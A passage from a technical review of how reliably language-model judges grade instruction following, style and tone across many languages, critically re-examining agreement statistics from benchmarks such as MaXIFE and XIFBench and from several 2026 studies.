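4. the English questions, each labelled with its category

For each question, the judge writes a short observation and then YES or NO. Because a language model generates text from beginning to end, writing the observation first lets it influence the decision instead of only justifying it afterwards. Human reviewers can also check the observations. Grading one model's 3,348 responses cost about $24, or less than a cent each.

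XIFBench's judge may answer YES only if the response meets the requirement "without any errors, omissions, ambiguities, or deviations, even minor ones". This is easy to apply to a limit of three sentences, but it is unclear what would count as a minor deviation in humour. If a funny response has one flat sentence, MaXIFE's judge could give it 0.7, while XIFBench's judge must either ignore the sentence or fail the response.

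Li and colleagues summarize the decisions in two measures:

- **Requirement Following Rate (RFR)** = requirements met / all requirements
- **Instruction Following Rate (IFR)** = instructions with every requirement met / all instructions

Suppose a model answers three Hindi instructions that have two, three and five requirements, and meets two, two and four of them. Its RFR is 8/10, or 80%. Only the first response met all its requirements, so the IFR is 1/3, or 33%. The RFR pools all the requirements, which gives the longest instruction half the weight, while the IFR counts each instruction equally.

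The IFR is nearly always much lower, and it is easy to read too much into the gap. In English, GPT-4o had an RFR of 93.6% and an IFR of 76.9%. Li and colleagues take such gaps as a sign that models can follow individual constraints but struggle to carry out whole instructions. But with an average of 4.66 requirements per instruction, a model that met each one independently 93.6% of the time would satisfy all of them in about 73% of cases (0.936 to the power of 4.66). GPT-4o did slightly better than that, so its gap is no evidence of a special difficulty with whole instructions. (The paper also gives a total of 1,664 requirements, which would be only three per instruction. It may count repeated questions once.)

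Judge errors add up in the same way. Annotators agreed with about 95% of the judge's decisions in this benchmark. If the rest were spread at random, roughly a quarter of instructions with five requirements would contain at least one disputed decision. Judge errors therefore affect the IFR more than the RFR.

GPT-4o was also used at almost every stage. It wrote the constraints and the questions, helped to check the translations and judged the responses. If it misjudges what a Swahili reader finds humorous, no later stage is likely to correct the error.

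### English criteria for Hindi and Swahili

Fixed English questions nominally hold every language to the same standard. If evaluators translated "Is the tone light-hearted?" into five languages, small differences in wording could make the test easier in one language than in another, as happened with MaXIFE's Malay instruction for humour. Most judges have also been trained on more English than any other language.

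Some evidence suggests that judges work better with English criteria. In *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge*, Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2026) trained small judges to score Spanish and Basque responses from 1 to 5. They translated everything, including the rubric, in one version, and only the instruction and response in the other, leaving the rubric in English. Judges trained and used with English rubrics reached a correlation of 0.73 with the reference scores, compared with 0.56 for judges trained on fully translated material.

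This evidence is limited. GPT-4o wrote each test response to deserve a particular score, so the correlation measures how closely the judges' scores matched the intended ones, and Basque speakers might have scored the responses differently. The tasks were general, with rubrics specific to each question, and language models translated the training data. Poorly translated rubrics could account for part of the difference.

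A judge given English criteria may also apply English ideas of formality, respect or sarcasm. Hindi has three words for "you": the intimate *tū*, the familiar *tum* and the respectful *āp*. A Hindi response that uses *tum* but avoids slang could look formal by English standards, and the question "Is the language formal?" doesn't mention pronouns. In Swahili, people greet their elders with *shikamoo*, and leaving it out can be disrespectful in a way that has no English equivalent. Korean speakers sometimes make a remark sarcastic by using a form that is far too polite for the listener, which a judge applying English norms could mistake for sincere courtesy.

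A strong judge may take all this into account without a reminder. But XIFBench could not easily have shown whether its judge did, because the annotators for the paper's first version were not native speakers of Russian, Arabic, Hindi or Swahili. An easy precaution would be to keep the English question and add a note for each language, for example that formal Hindi normally addresses the reader as *āp*.

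XIFBench also leaves out constraints that depend on the properties of one language, such as capital letters, alliteration, puns and word counts. It sets length limits in sentences or paragraphs instead. This avoids many of the problems that rule-based checks have across languages. However, an instruction to use the respectful Hindi pronoun would fail the filter because it concerns grammar, while an instruction to write formally would pass, even though the pronoun is a large part of what makes Hindi formal.

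The annotators also labelled instructions that rely on culture-specific references, such as Jesus Christ or YouTube, and found no such references in 329 of the 465 hard instructions. Because these labels concern what an instruction mentions, a request for a humorous tone would presumably count as universal, even though people in different countries find different things funny.

### Translating the judge's prompt

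*Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, 2026) is the broadest test of how prompts affect multilingual judging. It compares nine prompting strategies on each of four open-weight judges: Aya Expanse 32B, Gemma 3 27B and two sizes of Qwen2.5. The 27 languages are English, French, German, Spanish, Catalan, Persian, Arabic and 20 African languages, including Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu. The judges gave more than a million scores from 1 to 5.

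The judges graded translations, summaries, answers to questions and solutions to mathematical problems, and none of these tasks concerned style or tone. The closest criterion is the top level for fluency in translation, which requires "natural tone and register". The judges are also well behind current models. The results are therefore better evidence that prompts can matter than of how much they matter for grading sarcasm today.

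Most of the graded texts were references written by people, so they deserved high scores, and a judge's score should not have changed with the language of its instructions. The table shows how far the average score moved when the team replaced an English prompt with one in the language of the text:

| Language | Aya 32B | Gemma 27B | Qwen 32B | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | +0.22 | +1.84 | −0.91 | −0.58 |
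| French | +0.20 | +1.24 | −0.68 | −0.74 |
| Persian | −1.19 | +1.25 | −0.37 | −0.78 |
| Swahili | −1.20 | +1.33 | −0.49 | −0.06 |
| Yoruba | −2.16 | +0.76 | +0.03 | −0.02 |
| Average of 19 languages | −0.32 | +0.83 | −0.20 | −0.10 |

Several of these shifts are very large for a scale that spans only four points. With a Swahili prompt, Gemma gave the same texts higher scores and Aya gave them lower ones. Translated prompts lowered fluency scores more than scores for the other translation criteria, which is a bad sign for judging style.

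Gemma's gains may reflect a problem with the plain English prompt rather than with English itself. With that prompt, Gemma gave much lower scores than the other judges, averaging 2.29 for answers to questions, and most other strategies also brought its scores close to theirs.

Native speakers checked the prompts for only some languages, so poor translation could explain some of the losses. However, both Qwen judges also gave lower scores in French, Spanish, Catalan and Persian, where native speakers had checked the prompts. The prompts also differed in content. The Catalan version in the paper calls the judge an expert and asks for an overall score, while the English one asks for a score on each criterion first.

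Comparisons with human raters show no general rule either. Mehrabi and colleagues had human scores for 12,565 translations involving African languages, and translated prompts gave Gemma its highest correlation with those scores (0.46) but Aya its lowest (0.22). Given the results for Spanish and Basque, an English prompt seems a sensible default, but evaluators should test it on their own judge.

Translation can also change an LLM judge's verdicts. When Yin translated the instruction and both responses from English into Chinese, 11–14% of pairwise verdicts changed.

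### Reasoning, examples and roles

Evaluators often ask a judge to reason step by step before it gives a score. In tests by Mehrabi and colleagues, scores for summaries were slightly more consistent across languages with this method. The spread between languages was 2.1% of the mean score with reasoning and 3.1% with the plain prompt. Adding a good and a bad example to the prompt gave 2.5%. The team didn't test step-by-step reasoning on translation, where scores varied most, so the averages across tasks (3.6% with reasoning and 13.5% with the plain prompt) aren't directly comparable.

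Scores can also be consistent but wrong. The African-language translations were the only texts outside English with human scores, so the study can't show whether step-by-step reasoning made judges more accurate in other languages. MaXIFE and XIFBench don't answer this question for tone either. Some of MaXIFE's prompts forbid any explanation and XIFBench's requires one, but the benchmarks differ in too many other ways for a fair comparison.

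Many newer models reason before they answer, whether or not the prompt asks for it. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested ten such models as judges, in English only. One task was to decide whether 600 answers to very hard questions were correct. Reducing the models' reasoning effort from medium to low changed accuracy by about 0.1 percentage points. On the 47 answers that the judges disagreed about most, the same reduction changed an average of 13.5% of verdicts, though this was not statistically significant. The judges were given the correct answers, so the task required much less interpretation than deciding whether a reply is sarcastic.

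In the multilingual study, judges agreed best with human raters when the prompt gave them the role of a professional translator who specializes in the language pair, such as English and Swahili. On the African-language translations, all four judges' correlations with human ratings were 0.02 to 0.08 higher under this prompt than under one that gave English instructions and told the judge not to penalize text for being in another language. A comparable role for style might be an experienced Hindi editor, but nobody has shown that it would help.

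Among the strategies that Mehrabi and colleagues compared, asking the judge to translate the text into English first gave the lowest average correlation with human scores. This strategy looks even less promising for style, because translation can remove what the judge is supposed to grade. French *tu* and *vous* both become "you", and a Korean speech level may disappear.

### Rating scales and strictness

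Vaugrante and Hagendorff also had their ten judges rate English sentences, 501 for sentiment and 521 for toxicity. They compared four scales: 1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1 and 0 to 100. They converted all the scores to the 1 to 7 scale that people had used to rate the same sentences. Sentiment is close to the positive and negative tones in MaXIFE, although judging one sentence is simpler than judging a whole response.

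Changing the scale moved a judge's average score by 0.06 points for sentiment and 0.19 for toxicity, with a maximum of 0.93 for one toxicity judge. Most of the problem came from the scale centred on zero. A harmless sentence should get −3 for toxicity on that scale, but zero looks like the natural score for a sentence with nothing wrong with it. That zero converts to a 4 on the other scale, which means "moderately toxic". Judges overrated toxicity by an average of 0.31 points on the zero-centred scale, and detailed prompts that explained the scores reduced the problem.

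Sarcasm, like toxicity, runs from none to a lot, so a scale from −3 to 3 would make the same mistake likely. Optimism and formality have real opposites, so a neutral midpoint makes more sense for them.

Judges' errors averaged 0.44 points per sentence on the two finer scales and 0.55 on the two coarser ones. Some of the difference may come from rounding, because the human scores were averages of 10 or 15 ratings and often fell between whole numbers, which a judge limited to whole numbers could not match. Finer scales are useful for measuring how sarcastic a text is. If the question is only whether the response followed the instruction, a yes/no decision avoids the need for a pass mark.

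Detailed prompts can also change which mistakes a judge makes. In the task with 600 answers, the judges were right 96.5% of the time on average, and the amount of detail in the prompt hardly affected this. But wrong answers that they accepted made up 81.3% of their errors with the shortest prompt and 52.4% with the longest. The longest prompt also included a rule that one critical error makes the whole response false, and this rule, rather than the extra length, may have made the judges stricter. XIFBench's rule against minor deviations could well have a similar effect on judgments of tone.

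In both studies, changing the judge usually mattered more than changing its prompt. On the 124 answers where the English judges almost all agreed, Gemini 3.7 Flash erred only by accepting wrong answers, and GPT-5.5 erred only by rejecting correct ones. Benchmark designers who replace a judge should regrade the old responses before comparing them with new ones.

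## How closely judges agree with human raters

MaXIFE and XIFBench compared their judges with people, and both reported agreement of around 95%. These figures are the main evidence that a language model can grade style and tone in many languages, but they are weaker evidence than they appear. Smaller studies from 2026 on formality, politeness and the tone of translations are more informative. On some English tasks, a judge did about as well as a second person would have, but the same kind of judge did clearly worse in Hebrew and Russian.

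### MaXIFE: a ratio of two averages

Liu and colleagues checked MaXIFE's judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by having people grade 100 sampled instructions in each of three languages. They report "consistency" of 97.3% in English, 95.2% in Malay and 94.6% in Zulu, and conclude that the judge is about as accurate in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones.

The appendix tables suggest that the 97.3% is based on ratios of average scores rather than raw agreement. For GPT-4o's English responses, human raters gave an average score of 95.3% and the judge gave 96.4%. Dividing the smaller by the larger gives 98.9%, the consistency printed in that row. The same division reproduces the printed consistency in 14 of the 15 rows (five models in three languages). The exception is Gemini 1.5 Pro in Zulu, where it gives 92.6% and the table has 93.3%.

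The ratio of the two averages matches the printed figure in rows where subtracting their difference from 100% does not. For GPT-3.5 Turbo in Zulu, the averages are 38.8% and 32.4%. Their ratio is the printed 83.5%, while subtraction would give 93.6%. For GPT-4o, both methods give 98.9%.

The English headline figure comes from the same division, applied to the averages for all five models: 87.8 / 90.2 = 97.3%. The mean of the five English rows would be only 94.8%. The headline is higher because the judge scored two models above the human average and three below it, and these differences partly cancel out. (The Malay figure also fits, apart from rounding. The Zulu one should be 93.7%, not 94.6%.)

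A ratio of average scores can be 100% even when the judge and the human raters disagree on every response. Suppose the raters pass the first five of ten responses and fail the rest, while the judge does the opposite. Both have an average of 50%, so their "consistency" is 100%, but raw agreement is zero and kappa is −1.

The averages do put some limits on how much the judge and the human raters could have disagreed. The raters took an average of 4.7 points off GPT-4o's English responses, and the judge took off 3.6. Even if they never marked down the same response, their scores differed by an average of at most 8.3 points per response. For GPT-3.5 Turbo in Zulu, the average difference could be anywhere from 6.4 to 71.2 points. The averages are therefore least informative for weak models in low-resource languages, where checking the judge matters most.

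The averages are better evidence of how strict the judge was:

| Language | All five models: people | All five models: judge | Claude's responses: people | Claude's responses: judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 90.2% | 87.8% | 94.7% | 99.1% |
| Malay | 84.8% | 80.8% | 91.1% | 84.7% |
| Zulu | 71.7% | 67.2% | 87.0% | 83.5% |

Overall, the judge was stricter than human raters by 2.4 points in English, 4.0 in Malay and 4.5 in Zulu. The difference is modest, but it would make models look slightly worse in Malay and Zulu than they are.

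In the last two columns, Claude is grading its own responses. In English, it scored itself 4.4 points higher than the human raters did, and Gemini 1.5 Flash 8.1 points lower than they did. If the sample produced 100 scores per model, Claude's average of 99.1% for itself means it gave 97 full marks, three scores of 0.7 and no zeros. But in Malay and Zulu, it scored its own responses lower than the human raters did. A general tendency to favour itself should have appeared there too, so the English result may be partly chance.

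The differences are large enough to reorder the two best models. In English, the human raters put GPT-4o ahead of Claude by 0.6 points, while the judge put Claude ahead by 2.7. In Malay, the raters preferred Claude and the judge preferred GPT-4o, both by less than a point. These gaps are too small to mean much with only 100 instructions. The judge and the raters agreed on the order of the other three models in every language, so the judge seems good enough to tell a strong model from a weak one.

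### XIFBench: verdicts that raters had already seen

Li and colleagues, who built XIFBench, compared two ways of using GPT-4o as a judge. It agreed with people 94.7% of the time when it used their checklist of yes/no questions, and 60.9% of the time when it gave each response a single score from 1 to 10. This 34-point difference seems to strongly favor checklists.

The sample contained 360 responses, from three models answering 20 instructions in each of six languages. Two annotators saw each of GPT-4o's verdicts with its written observation and marked whether they agreed, rather than grading from scratch. Where they disagreed with a verdict, the researchers reversed it. The researchers used the resulting list as the correct answers for both methods.

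Under the guidelines, annotators were not supposed to treat the observations as evidence, but an annotator who is unsure whether a text has a neutral tone will probably still accept a verdict that comes with reasons. The 94.7% is the share of verdicts the annotators accepted, and independent grading would probably have given a lower figure.

The annotators also depended on machine translation for several languages. They were not native speakers of four of the six languages, and the guidelines allowed them to use Google Translate. An English translation is good enough to check whether a response has three sections or cites a scientific study, but it is a poor guide to register, which it can easily lose. The reported agreement of 95.4% in Hindi is therefore weak evidence about style.

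The comparison with single scores is also flawed because the 94.7% is a share of requirements, while the 60.9% is a share of whole responses. Disagreements add up over a checklist, so if they were spread at random, the judge and the annotators would agree on every item for only about 78% of responses. They would agree somewhat more often on whether a response met every requirement, because they can fault different requirements and still both conclude that the response fell short.

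The pass mark also put single scores at a disadvantage. Li and colleagues counted any score above 5 as meaning that the response met all its requirements, but a response that misses one requirement out of five might well deserve an 8. In English, the three models met every requirement for an average of 67% of the benchmark's instructions. A grader that passed everything would therefore have agreed with the checklist about 67% of the time, compared with 70% for single scores. Across the five languages other than Swahili, the figures are 62% for passing everything and 59% for single scores. Scores above 5 were evidently so common that they carried almost no information about full compliance, and a pass mark of 8 or 9 might have worked much better.

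The same effect appears in reverse in Swahili, where single scores reached 70%. Li and colleagues attribute this to two of the three models performing so badly that their responses usually scored below 5. Those responses also failed the checklist, so the two methods agreed on easy cases.

Easy cases also complicate the comparison between languages. The checklist's raw agreement with the annotators was 95.8% in English and 92.3% in Swahili. But the three models met about 90% of requirements in English and about half in Swahili, so two graders would agree by chance more often in English. If the annotators passed requirements at those same rates, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be roughly 0.77 in English and 0.85 in Swahili. Agreement may therefore be better in Swahili despite the lower raw figure, though many of the Swahili failures were presumably obvious.

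Checklists are probably still more accurate than single scores for judging whether a response followed all its instructions, but their advantage is likely far smaller than 34 points.

### Formality in four languages

A fairer test has people grade the texts without seeing the judge's answers, then compares how well the judge agrees with one person to how well that person agrees with another. Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026), in *A Universal Vibe?*, come close to this for formality. They altered a language model's internal activity to make its writing more or less formal, and used GPT-4o mini to score the results from 0 (very informal) to 1 (very formal). To check the scores, they had a fluent speaker of each of four languages rate 30 texts. For English and Hebrew, they also measured how well human raters agreed with each other.

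The measure of agreement is the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores have a perfect positive linear relationship and 0 when they have no linear relationship. Scoring more strictly by a constant amount doesn't change the correlation, but the judge's average score was within 0.10 of the human average in every language.

| Language | Judge and human | Human and human |
|---|---|---|
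| English | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| German | 0.80 | not measured |
| Hebrew | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| Russian | 0.37 | not measured |

The judge agreed with a person almost as well as two people agreed with each other in English, but clearly less well in Hebrew. Kialy and colleagues nonetheless conclude that the judge is within the range of human variability, citing earlier work in which people's formality ratings correlated at about 0.5 to 0.7. Their conclusion seems generous, since the Hebrew and Russian figures are both below that range.

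With only thirty texts per language, the true Russian correlation could lie anywhere from about 0 to 0.64 by the usual formula. The drop from English to Russian is still larger than chance alone would normally produce.

Disagreement between human raters limits how closely any judge's scores can correlate with theirs. Suppose each rater's score is the shared opinion of Hebrew speakers plus some random error, and the errors are equally large. If two raters correlate at 0.62, a judge that always gave the shared opinion would correlate with either of them at only the square root of 0.62, or about 0.79, because no judge could predict a rater's random error. The same calculation gives a limit of 0.90 for English.

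This makes it possible to estimate how much of the judge's weaker Hebrew result comes from disagreement among the raters. In English, the judge reached 85% of its limit (0.77 out of 0.90). Had it reached the same share of its limit in Hebrew, its correlation would have been about 0.67, but it was 0.47. On these assumptions, human disagreement accounts for the fall from 0.77 to 0.67, and the remaining 0.20 comes from either the judge or the small sample.

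Using more raters would raise the limit, because averaging their scores reduces random error. With three equally reliable Hebrew raters, a perfect judge could reach about 0.91.

Some of the disagreement also comes from instability in the judge's scores. When Kialy and colleagues reworded its prompt in two ways, the new scores correlated with the originals at only 0.77 across all four languages. The two sets of new scores correlated much more closely with each other (0.94), so the original wording may have been the outlier.

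The same model, GPT-4o mini, agreed with human raters much more closely when it only had to decide whether a particular word was slang or literal in its sentence, as with "fire" in "That movie was straight fire". The researchers labelled 100 Hebrew sentences by hand, half slang and half literal. The model found 49 of the 50 slang uses and wrongly flagged about four literal ones, for a kappa of about 0.90. It could evidently understand Hebrew slang, but it had more trouble turning an overall impression of a text into a number between 0 and 1, as did the Hebrew speakers themselves.

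### Politeness and indirect remarks

People also disagree when they choose between labels instead of giving a score. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, studied politeness in Werewolf, a party game in which players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf. They used GPT Luna 5.6 to sort English remarks into four kinds:

- **Direct:** "Vote for Ben."
- **Friendly:** "We make a great team, so let's vote for Ben."
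- **Deferential:** "Sorry to ask, but could you possibly vote for Ben?"
- **Indirect:** "Ben has been very quiet today."

(These examples are simplified. The paper uses the terms bald on-record, positive politeness, negative politeness and off-record.)

Two of the researchers independently labelled 52 remarks and agreed on 43, with a kappa of 0.77. The judge matched 39 of those 43 labels, with a kappa of 0.88. Because the second kappa covers only remarks on which the researchers agreed, it doesn't show that the judge agreed with people better than they agreed with each other.

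But the 43 remarks are probably the easiest, because the two researchers had already agreed on them. On each of the other nine, the judge could match at most one researcher. Its average agreement with an individual researcher over all 52 remarks was therefore between 75% and 84%, compared with 83% between the two researchers. This judge may have been about as reliable as a third person, which is still a good result.

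The judge did less well on 135 remarks from an earlier study, in which people gave feedback on something like a recital or a presentation. Raw agreement fell to 70% and kappa to 0.59. It recognised all 31 direct remarks but only one of the 14 indirect ones.

The researchers have a plausible explanation. The people who labelled the earlier set knew what each speaker privately thought, so they could tell that "It was interesting" was a veiled criticism when the speaker had privately rated the performance 0 out of 3. The judge saw only the words, and most people given only the words would have missed the criticism too.

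Sarcasm raises the same difficulty, but a judge of instruction following has the user's request for sarcasm as context. That should help it recognise a dry remark, though it might also lead it to label a sincere remark as sarcastic.

Agreement also depends on how much the sampled texts differ. In another part of the project, the two researchers compared pairs of passages and picked the one written in more limited English. When one passage used deliberately simple language and the other a much richer vocabulary, both researchers gave the expected answer for all 14 pairs. When one was only a paraphrase at the same level, the expected answer was "no meaningful difference", and both gave it for just 13 of 19 pairs. GPT Luna also ranked all the deliberately different versions correctly but answered "same" for only 63% of the paraphrases. A team that tests a judge on heavily sarcastic and completely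 sincere texts can therefore expect much higher agreement than it would find on the mild sarcasm of ordinary responses.

The two researchers barely agreed on whether politer versions of a remark kept its meaning. Their kappa was only 0.14, because one of them objected far more often than the other. A judge could have looked accurate or very inaccurate on this question, depending on which researcher supplied the labels. LoCar's Korean raters also disagreed, though less severely, about the formal *hapsyo* speech level.

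### Tone and audience in translation

Merx, Vylomova and Cohn (2026), in *Beyond "To whom it may concern"*, tested judgments of tone in five languages. They gave models English sentences to translate along with a note about the audience and purpose, for instance that the text was a sarcastic message between friends or a fairy tale for children. A native speaker of each language then gave 160 translations two scores out of 100. One was for preserving the meaning and the other for suiting the audience and purpose. Gemini 3 Flash graded the same translations. The table shows its correlation with the native speaker:

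| Language | Meaning | Fit to audience and purpose |
|---|---|---|
| French | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Indonesian | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Ukrainian | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Khmer | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| Javanese | 0.74 | 0.66 |

Judges agreed with human raters less on audience and purpose than on meaning in all five languages, and the gap was much larger in Ukrainian and Khmer than in French. A judge that is reliable on translation accuracy may therefore be less reliable on tone.

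Resource level explains only part of the pattern. Javanese has the least text of the five languages but a higher correlation for tone than Ukrainian, even though its speech levels are far more elaborate than the Ukrainian choice between two forms of "you". With only one rater per language, nobody can tell whether the Ukrainian figure is due to a weak judge or a rater with unusual tastes. Merx and colleagues advise treating the Ukrainian and Khmer findings as exploratory.

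Even these correlations may overstate how well the judge recognised tone. The native speakers' two scores correlated with each other at 0.86, since a garbled translation is rarely suitable for anyone. A judge could reach much of its agreement with them on tone just by spotting bad translations.

Translations that are accurate but have the wrong tone are a better test. The Khmer speaker gave one such translation 100 for meaning and 50 for fit, commenting that it was perfect but too harsh. Human scores for meaning and fit differed by more than 20 points for 12% of translations overall and 21% of those from conversations. The correlation between judge and human scores on those translations alone would be much more relevant to grading style, but with 160 translations per language, it would be based on about 20 per language.

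Merx and colleagues also tried Gemini 3.1 Pro, a larger model, with reasoning turned on. Its scores agreed with human ratings as well as the smaller model's did on meaning (average agreement was 0.80 for both) but slightly less well on tone (0.63 compared with 0.67). The difference is small, but it doesn't suggest that a more capable model will automatically judge tone better.

### Bashkir

Evidence for languages with very little digital text is scarce and mostly concerns the quality of the language, not its tone. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (Arabov and Khaybullina, 2026) compared LLM judges with native speakers of Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken mainly in the Russian republic of Bashkortostan. The judges scored text that other models had generated.

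For grammar and coherence, the judges' scores had a rank correlation of 0.33 to 0.46 with the native speakers' scores. Rank correlation compares only the order in which two graders place the texts. For language correctness, the correlation was 0.16, not significantly different from zero (p = 0.11). The researchers conclude that evaluating Bashkir text still requires native speakers.

These figures are well below those for French or even Javanese, although the tasks and judges differ, so a direct comparison is risky. A judge that cannot reliably recognise correct Bashkir is also unlikely to notice that a sentence is too casual for its reader. Quechua, which is in MaXIFE's lowest resource level, may present the same problem, and the validation at that level covered only Zulu.

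### Style against format in MCJudgeBench

MCJudgeBench, the English test of judges by Lee and colleagues, has 51 style constraints and 70 format constraints, so it should be useful for testing whether judges are worse at grading style than format.

The human labels appear reliable overall. Three annotators independently labelled a tenth of the instances, with a multi-rater kappa of 0.88. But a tenth of the benchmark contains only about five style constraints. The annotators could have disagreed about most of those and still had a high overall kappa, so the 0.88 doesn't show that people agree about style as well as they do about format.

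The benchmark also contains few failures. Lee and colleagues had a small model write the responses because a stronger one would have satisfied nearly every constraint. Even so, only 15% of the labels are "partial" or "no". If failures are equally common among all types of constraint, the benchmark has about eight style failures and ten or eleven format failures. Missing one more style failure would lower a judge's detection rate by about 13 percentage points. The difference between a judge's detection rates for style and format would therefore have to be very large to be distinguishable from chance.

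Judges also do worst on failures. Lee and colleagues found that good overall performance did not guarantee that a judge would recognise the rarer "partial" and "no" cases. To measure a detection rate to within about 10 percentage points either way, a test needs roughly 100 failures. If 15% of responses fail, that requires about 640 style constraints, more than twelve times as many as MCJudgeBench has. Researchers could collect enough failures with fewer constraints by asking a model to write responses in the wrong tone on purpose, as long as they include subtle mistakes as well as obvious ones.

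### How many studies check their judge

Researchers have doubted LLM judges in languages other than English for almost as long as they have used them. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of published research, cites two 2024 papers by Rishav Hada and colleagues as early evidence that judges are unreliable in low-resource settings. Both papers included judgments of summaries. Also in 2024, Watts and colleagues compared judges with people, using both individual scores and choices between two responses. The judges in these papers included GPT-4 and other models of its period, so the papers are better evidence of how long researchers have known about the problem than of how serious it is now.

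A search of titles and abstracts in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing, found 650 papers that mentioned LLM judges as of November 2025. Only 49 of these also contained a term such as "multilingual" or "low-resource". After a reading of those 49, the survey kept 33, about 5% of the 650.

At least 18 of the 33 papers compared their judge with human ratings or with a benchmark's correct labels. The survey counts a paper even if it made the comparison in only one language, so a team could use a judge in ten languages, check it only in English and still be counted. Ten of the 33 papers concerned instruction following and one concerned changing the style of a text, so the number that tested a judge on style or tone in a low-resource language must be very small.

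The search probably missed some relevant work. The abstracts of MaXIFE and XIFBench do not contain "judge", "evaluator" or any of the team's other search terms for judging, so the search would not have found either paper. The survey also counts any correlation or agreement measure as a check, whatever its quality, so MaXIFE's ratio of two averages would probably have qualified.

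## How scores shift with the language of the text

Few teams can afford native-speaking raters in twenty languages, so many test their judge by translating the same response into every language and comparing the scores. The scores should match if the content is the same.

A judge can make several kinds of error when the language of a response changes. It can be erratic, passing a response in German and failing the same response in Thai, with no pattern across languages. It can be lenient in one language, giving a higher average score in Hindi than in English. It can also favour one language when it compares an English answer with a Swahili one. These problems can occur separately. An erratic judge may have the same average in every language, and a lenient one may still rank every pair of responses correctly.

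### The same answer, different verdicts

Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested five judges, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, on five tasks covering 25 languages in total. They treated each judge's verdicts in each language as the work of a separate rater and measured agreement across languages with Fleiss' kappa, a form of kappa for three or more raters. They report an average of about 0.3, but the values in their main table average only 0.24 for yes/no verdicts and 0.17 for scores from 1 to 5.

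These numbers look dreadful, but they are hard to interpret. Every answer in the test was a correct reference answer, so a good judge should have passed them all, and kappa behaves badly when nearly everything passes. The pass rate and kappa together imply how often a judge gave the same verdict in any two languages:

| Judge and task | Answers passed | Kappa | Same verdict in two languages |
|---|---|---|---|
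| GPT-3.5 Turbo, question answering | 97.7% | 0.14 | 96% |
| GPT-4o, summaries | 65.6% | 0.54 | 79% |
| Llama 3.3, translations | 53.6% | 0.15 | 58% |

By kappa, GPT-3.5 Turbo was as inconsistent as Llama 3.3. But its verdicts differed between two languages only 4% of the time, while Llama's verdicts were close to random. GPT-4o had the highest kappa in the study, yet its verdicts still differed about a fifth of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo's low rate of disagreement doesn't make it the best judge of the three, because a judge that passed every answer would look perfect in a test with no wrong answers.

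Fu and Liu found that verdicts in European languages usually agreed best with those in English. They also found that neither larger models nor multilingual training reliably made a judge more consistent.

Consistency depends on what the judge has to look for. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) asked six judges yes/no questions about chatbot replies in English, French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi. Most of the replies concerned regulated fields such as finance. The questions included whether a reply contained warnings and whether it took account of cultural cues in the request.

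The researchers measured consistency across languages with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does. For replies on regulated fields, alpha averaged 0.69 for warnings and only 0.32 for cultural sensitivity. The second average leaves out GPT-4o mini, whose alpha is undefined because it gave the same answer every time. Percent agreement alone can be misleading. When judging whether a reply was a refusal, the judge Command-A gave matching verdicts 99.9% of the time, but its alpha was 0.00 because there were hardly any refusals.

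A warning is an explicit sentence that survives translation, whereas cultural sensitivity, like tone, depends on how the whole reply would strike a reader. This study comes as close to style as any that compares verdicts across languages, and it suggests that judges will be less consistent about sarcasm than about whether a reply recommends a colour. However, the team used Google Translate, and a reply that suits an English-speaking reader may be less suitable in Telugu, so some of the changed verdicts may have been correct.

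When Yin translated the material into Chinese, 11–14% of pairwise verdicts changed. Swapping the order of the two answers, with everything in English, changed 9–15%, so translation was about as disruptive as reordering. All four judges were less accurate in Chinese, by between 2.7 and 6.0 percentage points.

Swapping the order of the answers changed 18% of the judges' verdicts on average when the text mixed Chinese and English, and 12% when it was in English. Some of MaXIFE's instructions require several languages in one response, so judging may be less reliable for those too. This is only weak evidence, though, because MaXIFE's judge scores one response at a time.

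### Six models in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian

*Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation* (Chung and Freienthal, 2026) keeps the task the same and lets the texts vary. Six models wrote customer-support conversations in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian from identical templates, and GPT-5 mini judged them. To test instruction following, the judge had to infer from each conversation the settings the model had received, such as the industry, the customer's problem and the agent's level of experience, since a model that followed its instructions should have left enough clues to identify them.

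The ranking of the six models changed a great deal from one language to another. The researchers report that between six and nine of the 15 pairs of models swapped order when the language changed. (They report nine for Estonian and Finnish, but the averages in their table allow at most seven.) Two random rankings would differ on 7.5 pairs on average, so a model's rank in Estonian barely helped predict its rank in Finnish.

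Chung and Freienthal attribute the score differences mainly to the judge, because the settings were the same in every language. But the same settings don't produce the same text, and they acknowledge that the models' command of the three languages may vary. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.75 in Hungarian and 0.36 in Finnish. The judge, GPT-5 mini, may have read the Finnish conversations badly, or Claude may have left fewer clues in Finnish. Five other judges got almost the same results on the Finnish conversations, which fits a real difference in the texts at least as well as a flaw shared by all six judges.

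They also report that coherence rankings were completely inconsistent across languages, with correlations near or below zero. Their table doesn't support this. In it, the six models rank in nearly the same order in all three languages, with at most one or two pairs out of place, and the top two are at most 0.02 points apart.

The template required a professional tone, and the three native Estonian speakers often found the result too formal or full of phrases that seemed translated from English. One agent introduced himself with *Harald siin*, a literal translation of "Harald here" that Estonians would not usually say. A judge that applies an English idea of a professional tone could easily rate such phrasing as acceptable.

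### Higher scores for the same replies

Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, looked for a consistent score shift between languages by collecting scores for the same replies in 23 languages from four LLM judges and four reward models. A reward model is trained on people's preferences to give a reply to a request a single score, without written criteria.

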